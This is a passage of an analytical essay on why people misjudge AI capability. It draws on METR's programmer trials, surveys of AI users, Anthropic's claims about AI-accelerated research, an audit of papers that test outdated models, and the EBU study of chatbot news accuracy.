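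The same habits of generalising can also make people overestimate AI. Vafa and his co-authors describe a hypothetical model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees it succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all three, and so get more wrong answers than from a model that can only do arithmetic. In their data, short interactions left people overconfident about the largest models when the stakes were high. The 2023 experiment also found that people tended to overestimate AI's performance relative to their own. A free user who sees a weak model do something impressive could therefore overestimate it.

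Both studies are about how people generalise from one ability of a system to another. The access argument also assumes that people generalise from one model to another. Vafa and colleagues asked about unnamed, hypothetical models, so their data can't show whether someone who sees GPT-5.5 Instant fail expects GPT-5.5 Pro to fail too. The way people talk about AI probably encourages them to generalise between models. Eadicicco suggested that people disagree about AI partly because they use different types of it in different ways and call them all by the same name.

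### Do first impressions last?

*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that repeated use doesn't fully correct people's overestimates or underestimates of AI, because its true capability is hard to learn from experience. As evidence of underestimation, it cites experiments from 2015 in which people became especially reluctant to use a forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster.

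This helps explain why a bad impression might persist, but unlike a fixed algorithm, a free chatbot changes whenever the company replaces its model. When GPT-5.6 Luna became the free default in August 2026, regular users got much better answers without doing anything. If they kept underestimating AI, they did so despite new evidence.

Lasting underestimates are more plausible among the large group of people who gave up on AI early or never started using it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a US survey from autumn 2025, found that 44% of adults had used AI tools minimally or not at all, while 46% used them at least weekly. For someone who last used ChatGPT in 2023, the main obstacle to judging AI accurately is a lack of recent experience, and even the current free version would correct much of their impression.

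Karpathy relayed an anecdote about new experience changing people's minds about AI. Someone had suggested to him that OpenClaw, a program that lets people run AI agents, caused such a stir because many non-technical people who had known AI only as the ChatGPT website were using the latest agents for the first time.

### Surveys of use and belief

If better access led to more accurate beliefs, heavy users should know more about what AI can do. The Bryson Gillette survey, one of the few to test this knowledge, asked 2,000 adults whether AI could already do 16 things, such as translate correctly, deceive humans or run a successful company. Based on their answers, 24% scored high, 61% moderate and 15% low.

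The three groups used AI about equally often, though low scorers were more likely never to have used it (29% hadn't). So people who had never used AI tended to know less, but using it more often wasn't clearly linked to knowing more. Frequent users resembled low scorers in their views on regulation, with 39% of each group supporting unrestricted development of advanced AI.

The survey is limited evidence on whether people underestimate AI. A person could get a low score by missing things AI can do or by crediting it with things it can't, such as feeling genuine emotions. Some of the marking is disputable, such as on whether AI can act to prevent people from shutting it down. The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey, campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. Most importantly, the survey groups people by how often they use AI, not by whether they pay for it.

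Surveys that cover payment tend to focus on how people use AI or feel about it. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a monthly survey that began in October, covers how Americans feel about AI, how they use it and who pays for the AI they use at work. It could show whether people with paid access like AI more, which is different from whether they think it is more capable.

### An experiment with 1,041 ChatGPT users

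Experiments can show what using AI does to people's opinions, because the researchers decide who uses it. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age UK adults with ChatGPT accounts. They randomly split the participants into two groups, encouraging 504 people to use ChatGPT and telling the other 537 not to. Everyone did the same three tasks: improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answer questions about a complex text. They then answered questions about AI, their jobs and politics.

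The people who used ChatGPT were on average no more worried about losing their jobs to technology. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to see it as a serious threat or to want the government to limit it. These results contradicted two of the main predictions the researchers had registered in advance, that users would be more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI.

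The experiment didn't measure whether people discovered how good AI is. Someone who becomes less likely to call AI a threat to humanity may have decided that it is friendlier than they thought, or that it is weaker. Attitudes toward AI can also change without a matching change in estimates of its ability. A translator may hate AI because they think it is extremely capable, while a student may like a chatbot that often gets things wrong.

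The researchers considered this problem for the question about jobs. People may have found ChatGPT so useful that they thought only about how it would help them, which would imply a high opinion of AI's ability. Or they may have been so unimpressed that they saw no danger. The researchers preferred the first explanation because the great majority of people who used ChatGPT rated it as useful. That is reasonable, but a tool can be useful for polishing an email without being able to take over someone's job.

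The average also hid differences by education and sex. Among people without a degree, 6% of those without ChatGPT and 14% of those with it feared losing their job to someone with better technological skills. Among women, the share was lower with ChatGPT (7%) than without it (13%). On average, the ChatGPT users weren't more worried about themselves, but they were more in favour of government-funded training, which suggests that they expected AI to cause trouble for other people.

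The experiment took place in July 2023, so no one used a model stronger than GPT-4, and most people probably used GPT-3.5. Only 30% of participants normally used ChatGPT every week. The results might differ with an agent that completes a whole day's work. The researchers also assigned people to use ChatGPT or not, rather than to use a weaker or stronger version.

### Reasons to doubt the argument

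Plessas, who pays for both ChatGPT and Gemini, told New England Public Media (2026) that she thought free AI was good enough for most people. That is a good reason not to subscribe, but it doesn't refute Shumer's claim about perceptions, because a free model can be adequate for a shopping list and still give a poor idea of what the best agents can do. Fast Company went further and argued that people can learn a lot about the state of AI without paying. This is more plausible for factual questions and summaries than for long programming tasks.

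Another reply is that many people's doubts about AI have little to do with its ability. In the Pew survey, 40% of Americans said AI would be worse for society, about two-thirds said it was advancing too quickly, and 71% said it would make their personal data less secure. Someone can believe all of this and still think AI is extremely capable. The complaint about speed suggests that many people see progress, though some may be objecting to how fast companies are adding AI to their products. Using a stronger model might make these people more worried.

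Doubts about AI's reliability are similar. A lawyer who refuses to use AI may know exactly how good its best answers are but care more about the one answer in fifty that invents a precedent. Emily DeJeu, who teaches about AI in business at Carnegie Mellon University, told CNN that it would be "misguided" to judge what AI can do from free services alone. That advice is sound, but a low opinion of AI doesn't show that someone has made this mistake.

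People who pay for AI also differed from everyone else before they started paying. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) surveyed over 2,000 Americans in March. Among employed AI users, 38% of those on free plans used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for it themselves and 76% of those whose employers paid. Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens*, which uses card payments, found that about 5% of consumers earning over $150,000 paid for AI in early 2026, compared with 2.4% to 3.7% in the lower income groups.

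A survey might find that subscribers think AI is more capable than free users do. Stronger models might have impressed the subscribers, but it is just as possible that they subscribed because they were already impressed. Or their work might involve tasks that AI does well. Researchers could test whether access to stronger models changes people's views by randomly assigning them free or premium accounts, waiting a few months, and asking what they think AI in general can do. No such experiment seems to have been published.

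The closest evidence comes from a study of AI lie detection, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), in which about 370 participants worked with either an accurate AI model or an inaccurate one. Those with the inaccurate model were more likely to believe that AI was worse than the average human at the task. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.58. So people who get a weaker AI do seem to think less of it, though not by much. However, participants rated AI only at lie detection, so the study doesn't show whether those with the inaccurate model also thought less of AI at other tasks.

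## How paying users and laboratory staff can overestimate AI

People with access to the strongest models have seen more of what AI can do than free users have, but they can still overestimate it. Many expected AI to help before they paid for it, and they mostly use it for tasks it does well. They also tend to judge its benefits by impression instead of measuring them, and some work for the companies that sell it.

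### Who pays, and for what kind of work

Subscribers who are disappointed with AI can cancel, so those who remain have mostly had good experiences. Platformer reported that in a PwC survey of almost 50,000 workers, 92% of daily AI users said they were more productive than their peers. Platformer wrote that some of this perceived advantage was probably an illusion, but not all of it, because daily users are more likely to pay for the best tools.

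METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Those who used AI more, or who used the coding agents Claude Code or Codex, reported larger gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

The survey also shows how an honest answer about speed can overstate productivity. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. METR had expected a gap like this because AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher may save days of work by having AI build an interactive dashboard, but she probably would never have built it without AI.

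Measurements of coding sessions can also overstate how much AI helps. METR (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff did tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster with Claude Code in January 2026, but believed their true gain in productivity was substantially lower. The estimate covers only the tasks they chose to give the agent.

If Karpathy is right that companies train models hardest on programming, programmers are also at particular risk of overestimating what AI can do in other jobs. They see AI's fastest progress every day and may assume that lawyers and nurses see the same.

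It is less clear whether successes spread further than failures. The viral car wash videos showed failures, but success stories are harder to check. METR looked closely at the seven survey respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could find public results of the work for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Another respondent probably had agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the gain was in quantity rather than quality.

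### A trial with 16 experienced programmers

The best evidence that skilled users can misjudge AI comes from a randomised trial at METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who maintained large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available in spring 2025.

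The researchers measured the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. They adjusted for differences in difficulty between the two sets of tasks. They also asked outside experts to guess the result.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
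| Programmers' own forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it and later believed they had needed 80. The measured effect implies 119. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could estimate time reasonably well in general. But they misjudged the difference AI made, and their estimate of it barely changed after weeks of use.

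Screen recordings show that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Some said that working with AI took less effort. The researchers couldn't tell whether this contributed to the slowdown, but it might explain why the programmers thought AI had sped them up, since easier work can feel faster.

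These programmers had good access and most had used language models for tens or hundreds of hours, so neither a weak model nor inexperience with AI explains their mistake. But the trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly be from 2% to 39%. The participants also knew their code extremely well, so AI had less to add. Becker and colleagues warned that AI could save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

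### The follow-up, with newer tools

The finding of a slowdown is probably out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

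METR called the data "very weak evidence" of how much AI was helping, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take AI two hours but him 20, in case he had to do them without it. The experiment therefore missed the tasks where AI saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates.

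Enthusiasm can thus bias the evidence in either direction. Enthusiasts may exaggerate their gains in surveys, but their absence from this experiment made AI look less useful.

The first trial also found that programmers' impressions were off by about 40 percentage points, and this result is harder to dismiss as out of date. METR's own employees, who know the result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in its 2026 survey. METR leans towards the explanation that they are more realistic, but they may be overcorrecting. The median respondent remembered AI raising the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when the first trial was running. The survey covered different people from the trial and asked about value, so the respondents may be right, but the trial gives some reason to doubt memories like these.

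Faster coding can also create work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the company Faros on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than output. A programmer who rarely reviews colleagues' code might notice only the increased output.

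### What laboratory staff stand to gain

Laboratory employees use the best models and can watch new ones improve before release. They also have incentives to believe that progress is fast, because fast progress makes their employer more valuable and their work more important. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion in the largest stock market flotation in history. Staff who own shares could become very rich if investors are as optimistic as they are. Employees also spend their days with colleagues who have staked their careers on AI too.

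However, these stakes don't always favour one conclusion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites fast progress as a reason to slow down, which could cost his company money. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* calls this an unresolved commercial tension, because the same companies are asking investors to pay for more powerful systems. A warning that AI is dangerously capable also advertises it. But Infobae notes that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and said the industry was gambling with people's lives, had already made much the same assessment as Amodei. His warning is hard to explain as an attempt to sell shares.

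### Anthropic's claims and its numbers

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Soon afterwards, his company, Anthropic, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which included an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude was doing.

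The index runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works with no human involved). At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, and didn't reach level 5 in any area. Anthropic worked this out from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that there was no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carried risks.

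The index rose quickly, from under 1% to 26% in six months, but it measures who does the work, not how quickly the company's models improve. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but researchers still have to wait for computing power, its work may speed up progress only a little.

Anthropic had been much more cautious about speed in April 2026, when it wrote that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. Yet a month earlier, the median employee in a company survey had said AI quadrupled their output, and in the second quarter of the year Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

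These figures can all be roughly right. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from the code. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI doesn't help with the other half, a standard economic model gives

gain per researcher = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt in which the gain per researcher counts with an exponent of 0.55. With the same amount of computing power, this gives

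overall gain = 2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8

So eight times as much code could mean less than twice as much progress. The gain would be smaller still if AI writes longer code to do the same job, as METR's first trial suggested it might. Correcting for this lowers Kwa's estimate of the gain per researcher to between 1.8 and 2.1. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, but the calculation shows how an employee could accurately report a huge increase in code and still greatly overestimate how much faster AI is improving.

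By November, the evidence for Amodei's claim was stronger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on extensive access to the company. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes its main finding, that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Taken literally, this means AI alone raised the rate to about 1.8 times its earlier level, slightly short of a doubling.

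Anthropic itself may have been too cautious. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Days before METR published the review, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Companies have strong legal reasons not to mislead investors in such filings.

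Outsiders can't check most of this. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of it. METR also relied on Anthropic's internal capability index instead of Epoch's public one. Hyperdimensional reports that the sceptics included David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, so working at a laboratory doesn't make people believe every claim of rapid progress. But both work for Anthropic's competitors, as does Hyperdimensional's author, who is at OpenAI.

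The futurist Ramez Naam was more sceptical in September. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he argued, partly from OpenAI's data on research tasks, that AI could still automate only short pieces of the research process and that there was no sign yet of progress accelerating. He estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. METR's later finding counts against his view that progress wasn't accelerating, at least at Anthropic. But progress can double in speed without the loop becoming self-sustaining, so his main argument could still be right. He also admitted that he could be wrong, as forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

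### Do measurements lag behind what staff see?

Insiders can reply that outside measurements arrive too late. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Many people changed their forecasts after METR's assessment. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi asked why they had needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about the pace of their internal progress, and thought many of those forecasts should have changed months earlier.

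METR's experiments support part of this reply. The first trial, published in July 2025, tested tools from February to June of that year. The second broke down partly because programmers had come to depend on AI. Studies that need people to work without AI get harder to run as AI becomes more useful, so the biggest gains may be the hardest to measure.

Amodei's claim also came two months before METR's assessment, which at least partly supported it. Anyone who dismissed the claim for lack of public measurements would have been slower to recognise the acceleration. But the programmers in the first trial had first-hand experience too, and they were wrong even about whether AI saved them time. Staff may be the first to notice that a new model can do something the old one couldn't, and they can check this by trying it. It is much harder for them to judge from their own work how much faster the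 whole company is moving.

### Enthusiasm among people who know less about AI

People without the best access can also overestimate AI. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel, in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), found that people who knew less about AI were typically more open to using it. They found this in data from several countries and in six further studies. People with less knowledge were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did things that seemed to require human qualities.

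A free user who knows little about how AI works may therefore be more impressed by a weak model than an engineer is by a strong one. But the researchers found that beliefs about AI's capability didn't explain the pattern, so these users may be more eager to use AI without thinking it more capable.

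## Academic studies and news tests that use weaker models

Many people learn what AI can do from reports of tests. Each test covers one or a few models in particular settings, and those details can disappear as the result spreads. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives a hypothetical example that combines common features of recent papers. A clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, without reasoning, tools or web search. The researchers write in the abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper runs the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads both decides that AI can't diagnose patients.

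Nobody in this example has lied. The doctor may pay $200 a month for a much better model and still base her opinion of AI diagnosis on a test of a weak one.

Gringras and Salahshoor's audit covers the steps from the tested model to the abstract. They didn't follow any result into the news or ask readers what they believed.

### How the Frontier Lag audit worked

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of academic work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned terms such as "ChatGPT" or "large language model". They found 112,303, of which 18,574 tested at least one named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. They focused on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They couldn't afford to have people classify this many papers by hand, so they used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to extract the details from titles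 and abstracts. For 4,766 papers, it also used the full text.

They calculated each paper's distance from the public frontier as

gap = ECI of the best public model on the test date − ECI of the best model in the paper

If a paper tested several models, only the strongest counted, which usually made the gap smaller. Most papers don't say when the test took place. For those, they assumed

test date = publication date − 180 days, or the model's release date if that was later

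Suppose a paper from 1 October 2024 tested GPT-4o. The 180-day rule gives a test date of 4 April, but GPT-4o came out on 13 May, so the test date becomes 13 May. GPT-4o was the best public model that day, so the gap is zero.

The median gap was 10.45 ECI points across the 12,668 scorable papers. This is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are one major version and one size apart. About 17% of papers had a gap of zero. The median ranged from 3 points in scientific reasoning to almost 13 in education.

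The gap grew by an average of 4.07 points a year. The best public models improved by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the models in papers improved by around 8. The gap didn't grow steadily, though, and its median was 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. In 2023 the most common model was GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 was already available. GPT-4 became the most common in early 2024, when few models were much better. It was still the most common in the third quarter of 2025, although many much better models were available by then.

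### How the result depends on dates and names

Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that a gap above zero was almost certain in advance, because researchers can't test anything better than the best public model. The informative result is the size of the gap, which changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Median gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 10.45 |
| Tests without a stated date took place on the day of publication | 14.84 |
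| Tests without a stated date took place a year before publication | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state the test date | 3.52 |
| "ChatGPT" without a version means GPT-4o from May 2024 | 9.01 |
| Leave out papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version | 7.49 |
| "ChatGPT" without a version means the best model on any ChatGPT plan | 2.21 |

Only 18.4% of the full texts gave a test date. For the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median falls to 3.52 points, and there are two likely reasons. Most tests may take place earlier than the 180-day rule assumes, when the best models were weaker. In that case, the main analysis compares papers with models that didn't exist at the time of the tests. The similar result for tests a year before publication fits this explanation. But researchers who give a date may also take more care to choose a recent model. Applying the 180-day rule to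 the same 746 papers would show how much of the difference comes from the rule.

The gap on the test date is a fair way to judge researchers' choices, but the gap at publication matters more for readers because that is when the paper begins to influence them. The median gap at publication is about 15 points, and a paper's gap keeps growing for as long as people cite it.

The audit's other big assumption is that the 1,897 papers whose main model is listed only as "ChatGPT" used GPT-3.5, even if they appeared long after free users got GPT-4o. The full text of 189 of them named a specific OpenAI model. Among these, the assumption had made the gap too large in 119 cases, had no effect in 70 and never made it too small. That is a clear bias, though correcting these papers left the overall median at 10.45. The assumption is also more reasonable than it sounds, since 46 of 75 such papers with tests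 dated after GPT-4o's release had used an older model.

Two human coders checked a sample of the papers. Their agreement on which model was the main one had a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers' plan required at least 0.80. The plan called for a halt below that minimum, but the check the researchers ran measured something easier and passed. The researchers report this themselves, and the median stays above 10 points under the other methods they tried for choosing the main model.

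The audit may understate the gap in one respect. ECI scores reflect a model's best setting, so if a paper tested a reasoning model with reasoning off, the score overstates the capability the paper tested. Readers often can't tell whether this happened, because only 21.2% of the 524 full texts on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on. Among abstracts, the share was 2.2%.

The audit's main limitation is that it didn't rerun any study on a better model, so it can't show how many conclusions would change. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the possible effect with a programming benchmark, on which nine downgrades, such as removing tools, reduce a score from 80.8% to 9.9%. They measured only three of these downgrades directly, and each of those also involved switching to an older model, so the example is weak evidence about the typical paper.

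### When a stronger sibling was available

Some papers use a model that is weak because it is old. Others use a model that had a stronger counterpart from the start, such as Claude 3 Sonnet when Claude 3 Opus was also available. Gringras and Salahshoor call the second case "tier lag". They count a case only if the counterpart belonged to the same model family, scored higher, was available at the time of the test, and came out within 90 days of the tested model.

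About a third of the scored papers (4,014) met these conditions, and their median tier lag was 12.63 points. In 2,588 of them, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023 and GPT-4 from March 2023. The audit's data puts these releases exactly 90 days apart, but OpenAI dates GPT-4's release to 14 March, which makes it 91 days and breaks the 90-day rule. With OpenAI's date, the median falls to 8.54 points. Only 49 papers drop out, so most of the affected papers must have matched with a different sibling model and a smaller tier lag.

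The result is not very precise, because moving one date by a day changes it by four points. It also can't show that tier lag exists, because the sample includes only papers that tested a model with a higher-scoring sibling, so every gap is positive. On another scale, the Artificial Analysis index, the median gap is zero, and Gringras and Salahshoor do not establish why.

Still, the most common pair of models is the same one that separated free ChatGPT users from subscribers in 2023. The audit doesn't show why researchers chose the weaker model. They may have wanted to save money, or to study what most people used.

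### Conclusions about "AI" in general

A study of a weak model does little to mislead readers if it makes clear that its findings apply only to that model. It can mislead them if it makes a class-level claim, which is a conclusion about "AI" or "language models" in general based on tests of particular models. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts make such a claim (confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%).

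This estimate corrects for the language model's errors in reading the abstracts, using 231 papers labelled by the two human coders. It would be 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on which coder's labels are the standard, so "about half" is a safe description. The share also seems to be rising. The coders marked 42% of the papers from 2022 to 2024 as class-level, and 60% of those from 2025 and 2026. Papers have become more likely to discuss "AI" as a whole while the differences between models and settings have grown.

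Not every class-level claim is misleading. A study that finds the same weakness in all ten strong models it tests has some basis for a general conclusion, but the audit counts it the same as a study of one old model. How often several problems occur together is a better guide to the number of misleading papers. In medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, 8.9% of papers tested a model at least 12 points behind, left out important information about the setup, made a class-level claim and didn't compare the AI with humans. The share rises to 36.8% when papers need the first two problems but only at least one of the last two.

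Claims about AI as a whole can also make readers overestimate it. If a study finds that a frontier model tutors well and concludes that "AI" tutors well, a school may buy a cheaper product built on a much weaker model.

### Negative conclusions and outdated models

Gringras and Salahshoor predicted before their analysis that papers with negative conclusions would use older models than papers with positive ones, as one would expect if old models were making academic research too pessimistic. The results didn't support this. Papers with negative conclusions used models that were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, but the confidence interval ran from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away, so there was no clear difference in either direction.

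Some subgroups did show a difference, but its direction varied. Papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than those with positive conclusions in 2024 and in journals, but stronger ones from 2025 onwards and among preprints (papers posted before peer review). The researchers fitted 14 versions of this analysis without correcting for the number of attempts, so a few differences could be due to chance. The labels for positive and negative conclusions were also somewhat unreliable.

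The result counts against the idea that sceptical researchers pick weak models to make AI look bad, or that weak models are the main source of negative papers. Old models can still mislead readers, because even a positive conclusion can understate what AI can do. A 2025 paper might report that GPT-3.5 passed an exam, for example, and leave readers thinking that this is the best AI can do. If optimists and pessimists both use outdated models, research as a whole can lag behind current AI without favouring either side.

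### The age of models in medical research

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found a similar trend with a different measure. It covered 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 in PubMed, the main index of medical research. For the 5,775 that named a model with a known release date, it measured the time between the release of the newest model in the study and the study's publication. The average grew from four months (1.33 quarters) to eighteen months (6.08 quarters).

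The average age of the models rises if researchers keep using the same ones, because a discontinued model gets a quarter older every quarter. If researchers had kept using the mix of models they used in 2023, the average would have reached almost 11 quarters. Switching to newer models therefore prevented a little over half of that increase.

The two studies can rate the same paper differently. Bin Tareaf and colleagues count only time, so they would treat a paper that tests GPT-4o mini in the month of the model's release as up to date, while Gringras and Salahshoor would find a large capability gap. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also measure up to publication, so their figure includes peer-review delays, which Gringras and Salahshoor try to exclude. Both studies find a widening gap, and their agreement is encouraging because their methods are so different, but neither replicates the other.

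The medical study also found that the most rigorous research used the oldest models. The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with three months for preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that this gap comes from researchers' choice of models rather than the slowness of trials. They note that 62% of the trials tested a discontinued model family, and that trials of current families were no further behind than other studies.

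Slow trials could still explain much of the difference. Their method treats a study that names GPT-4 as if it had used the latest GPT-4 release available at publication, which hides much of a trial's delay for families that still get updates. It also counts a trial that began in 2023 with GPT-3.5 as having picked a discontinued family, even though free ChatGPT ran on that model at the time. In addition, the comparison of current families includes only 22 trials.

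### A news test by 22 broadcasters

Academic papers mostly reach the public second-hand, while news organisations can publicise their own tests. The best-known of these tests is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the BBC led for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions about the news, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sources, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact. They also rated answers to extra questions on local topics, for a total of about 3,000 answers.

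The study found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers to the shared questions. Sourcing issues, such as a missing link or a link that didn't support the claim, were the most common (31%). Significant accuracy issues affected 20% of answers.

The broadcasters used the free versions of all four assistants, to match what most people probably experience. This was a sound choice for their question because few ChatGPT users pay, and broadcasters would have learned little from premium models about the answers their audiences were getting. The EBU's conclusion that assistants "are still not a reliable way to access and consume news" fits this evidence well.

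The same choice makes the study a poor guide to the best AI of the time. ChatGPT's free default was still GPT-4o, which was far behind the best public model. By the time the EBU published its results in October, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, so the ChatGPT figures were out of date even for free users.

But a paid model might not have done much better. In tests OpenAI reported in August 2026, its free and paid models made factual errors at similar rates. Sourcing problems may also depend as much on how a company builds search into its product as on the model. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants were all below 25%. The questions also asked each assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. Without paid versions for comparison, nobody can say how much of the 45% came from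 using free ones.

The BBC also compared its own results with those of an earlier round, published in February 2025. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. But the report says it used free versions "this time", which suggests the first round used at least some that were not free. The drop may therefore reflect different versions as well as better models.

### What the headlines left out

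The report says on its method page and under its charts that the broadcasters tested free versions. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), doesn't mention this and says the problem is systemic and isn't tied to any language, market or assistant. The Canadian site Castanet's short story, *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time*, is based partly on the press release and doesn't mention free versions either. Reporter.gr's Greek headline, *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, likewise attributes serious errors and misinformation to "AI assistants".

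In this case the press release left out the qualification, so reporters outside the project who relied on it alone couldn't have known which versions the broadcasters had tested.

The headlines simplified the finding in two other ways. The 45% includes answers whose main fault was a missing source, although "make mistakes nearly half of the time" suggests factual errors. The figure also depends heavily on Gemini, which had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three products. Without Gemini, the overall share would have been about 34%.

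"AI assistants" is a reasonable shorthand for someone deciding whether to get news from a free chatbot. It becomes misleading when readers take the number as a measure of what AI can do, though it isn't clear how many did. The foreword to the EBU report cites BBC research in which just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, so with news, the more common mistake may be to trust weak models too much.

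The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 44% of people who use chatbots for news trusted the news they provide, compared with 17% of non-users. Non-users rely mostly on other people's accounts, and headlines like these may contribute to their distrust. But people who distrust chatbots are also less likely to start using them.

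### News tests since then

In October 2025 the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The Polish readership research organisation Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa presented its own replication in January 2026. Markowska (2026), who works there, wrote in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that the results were similar to those from other countries. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first in a series of reports by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact on its chatbot benchmark. The series could show how chatbots' answers change over time.

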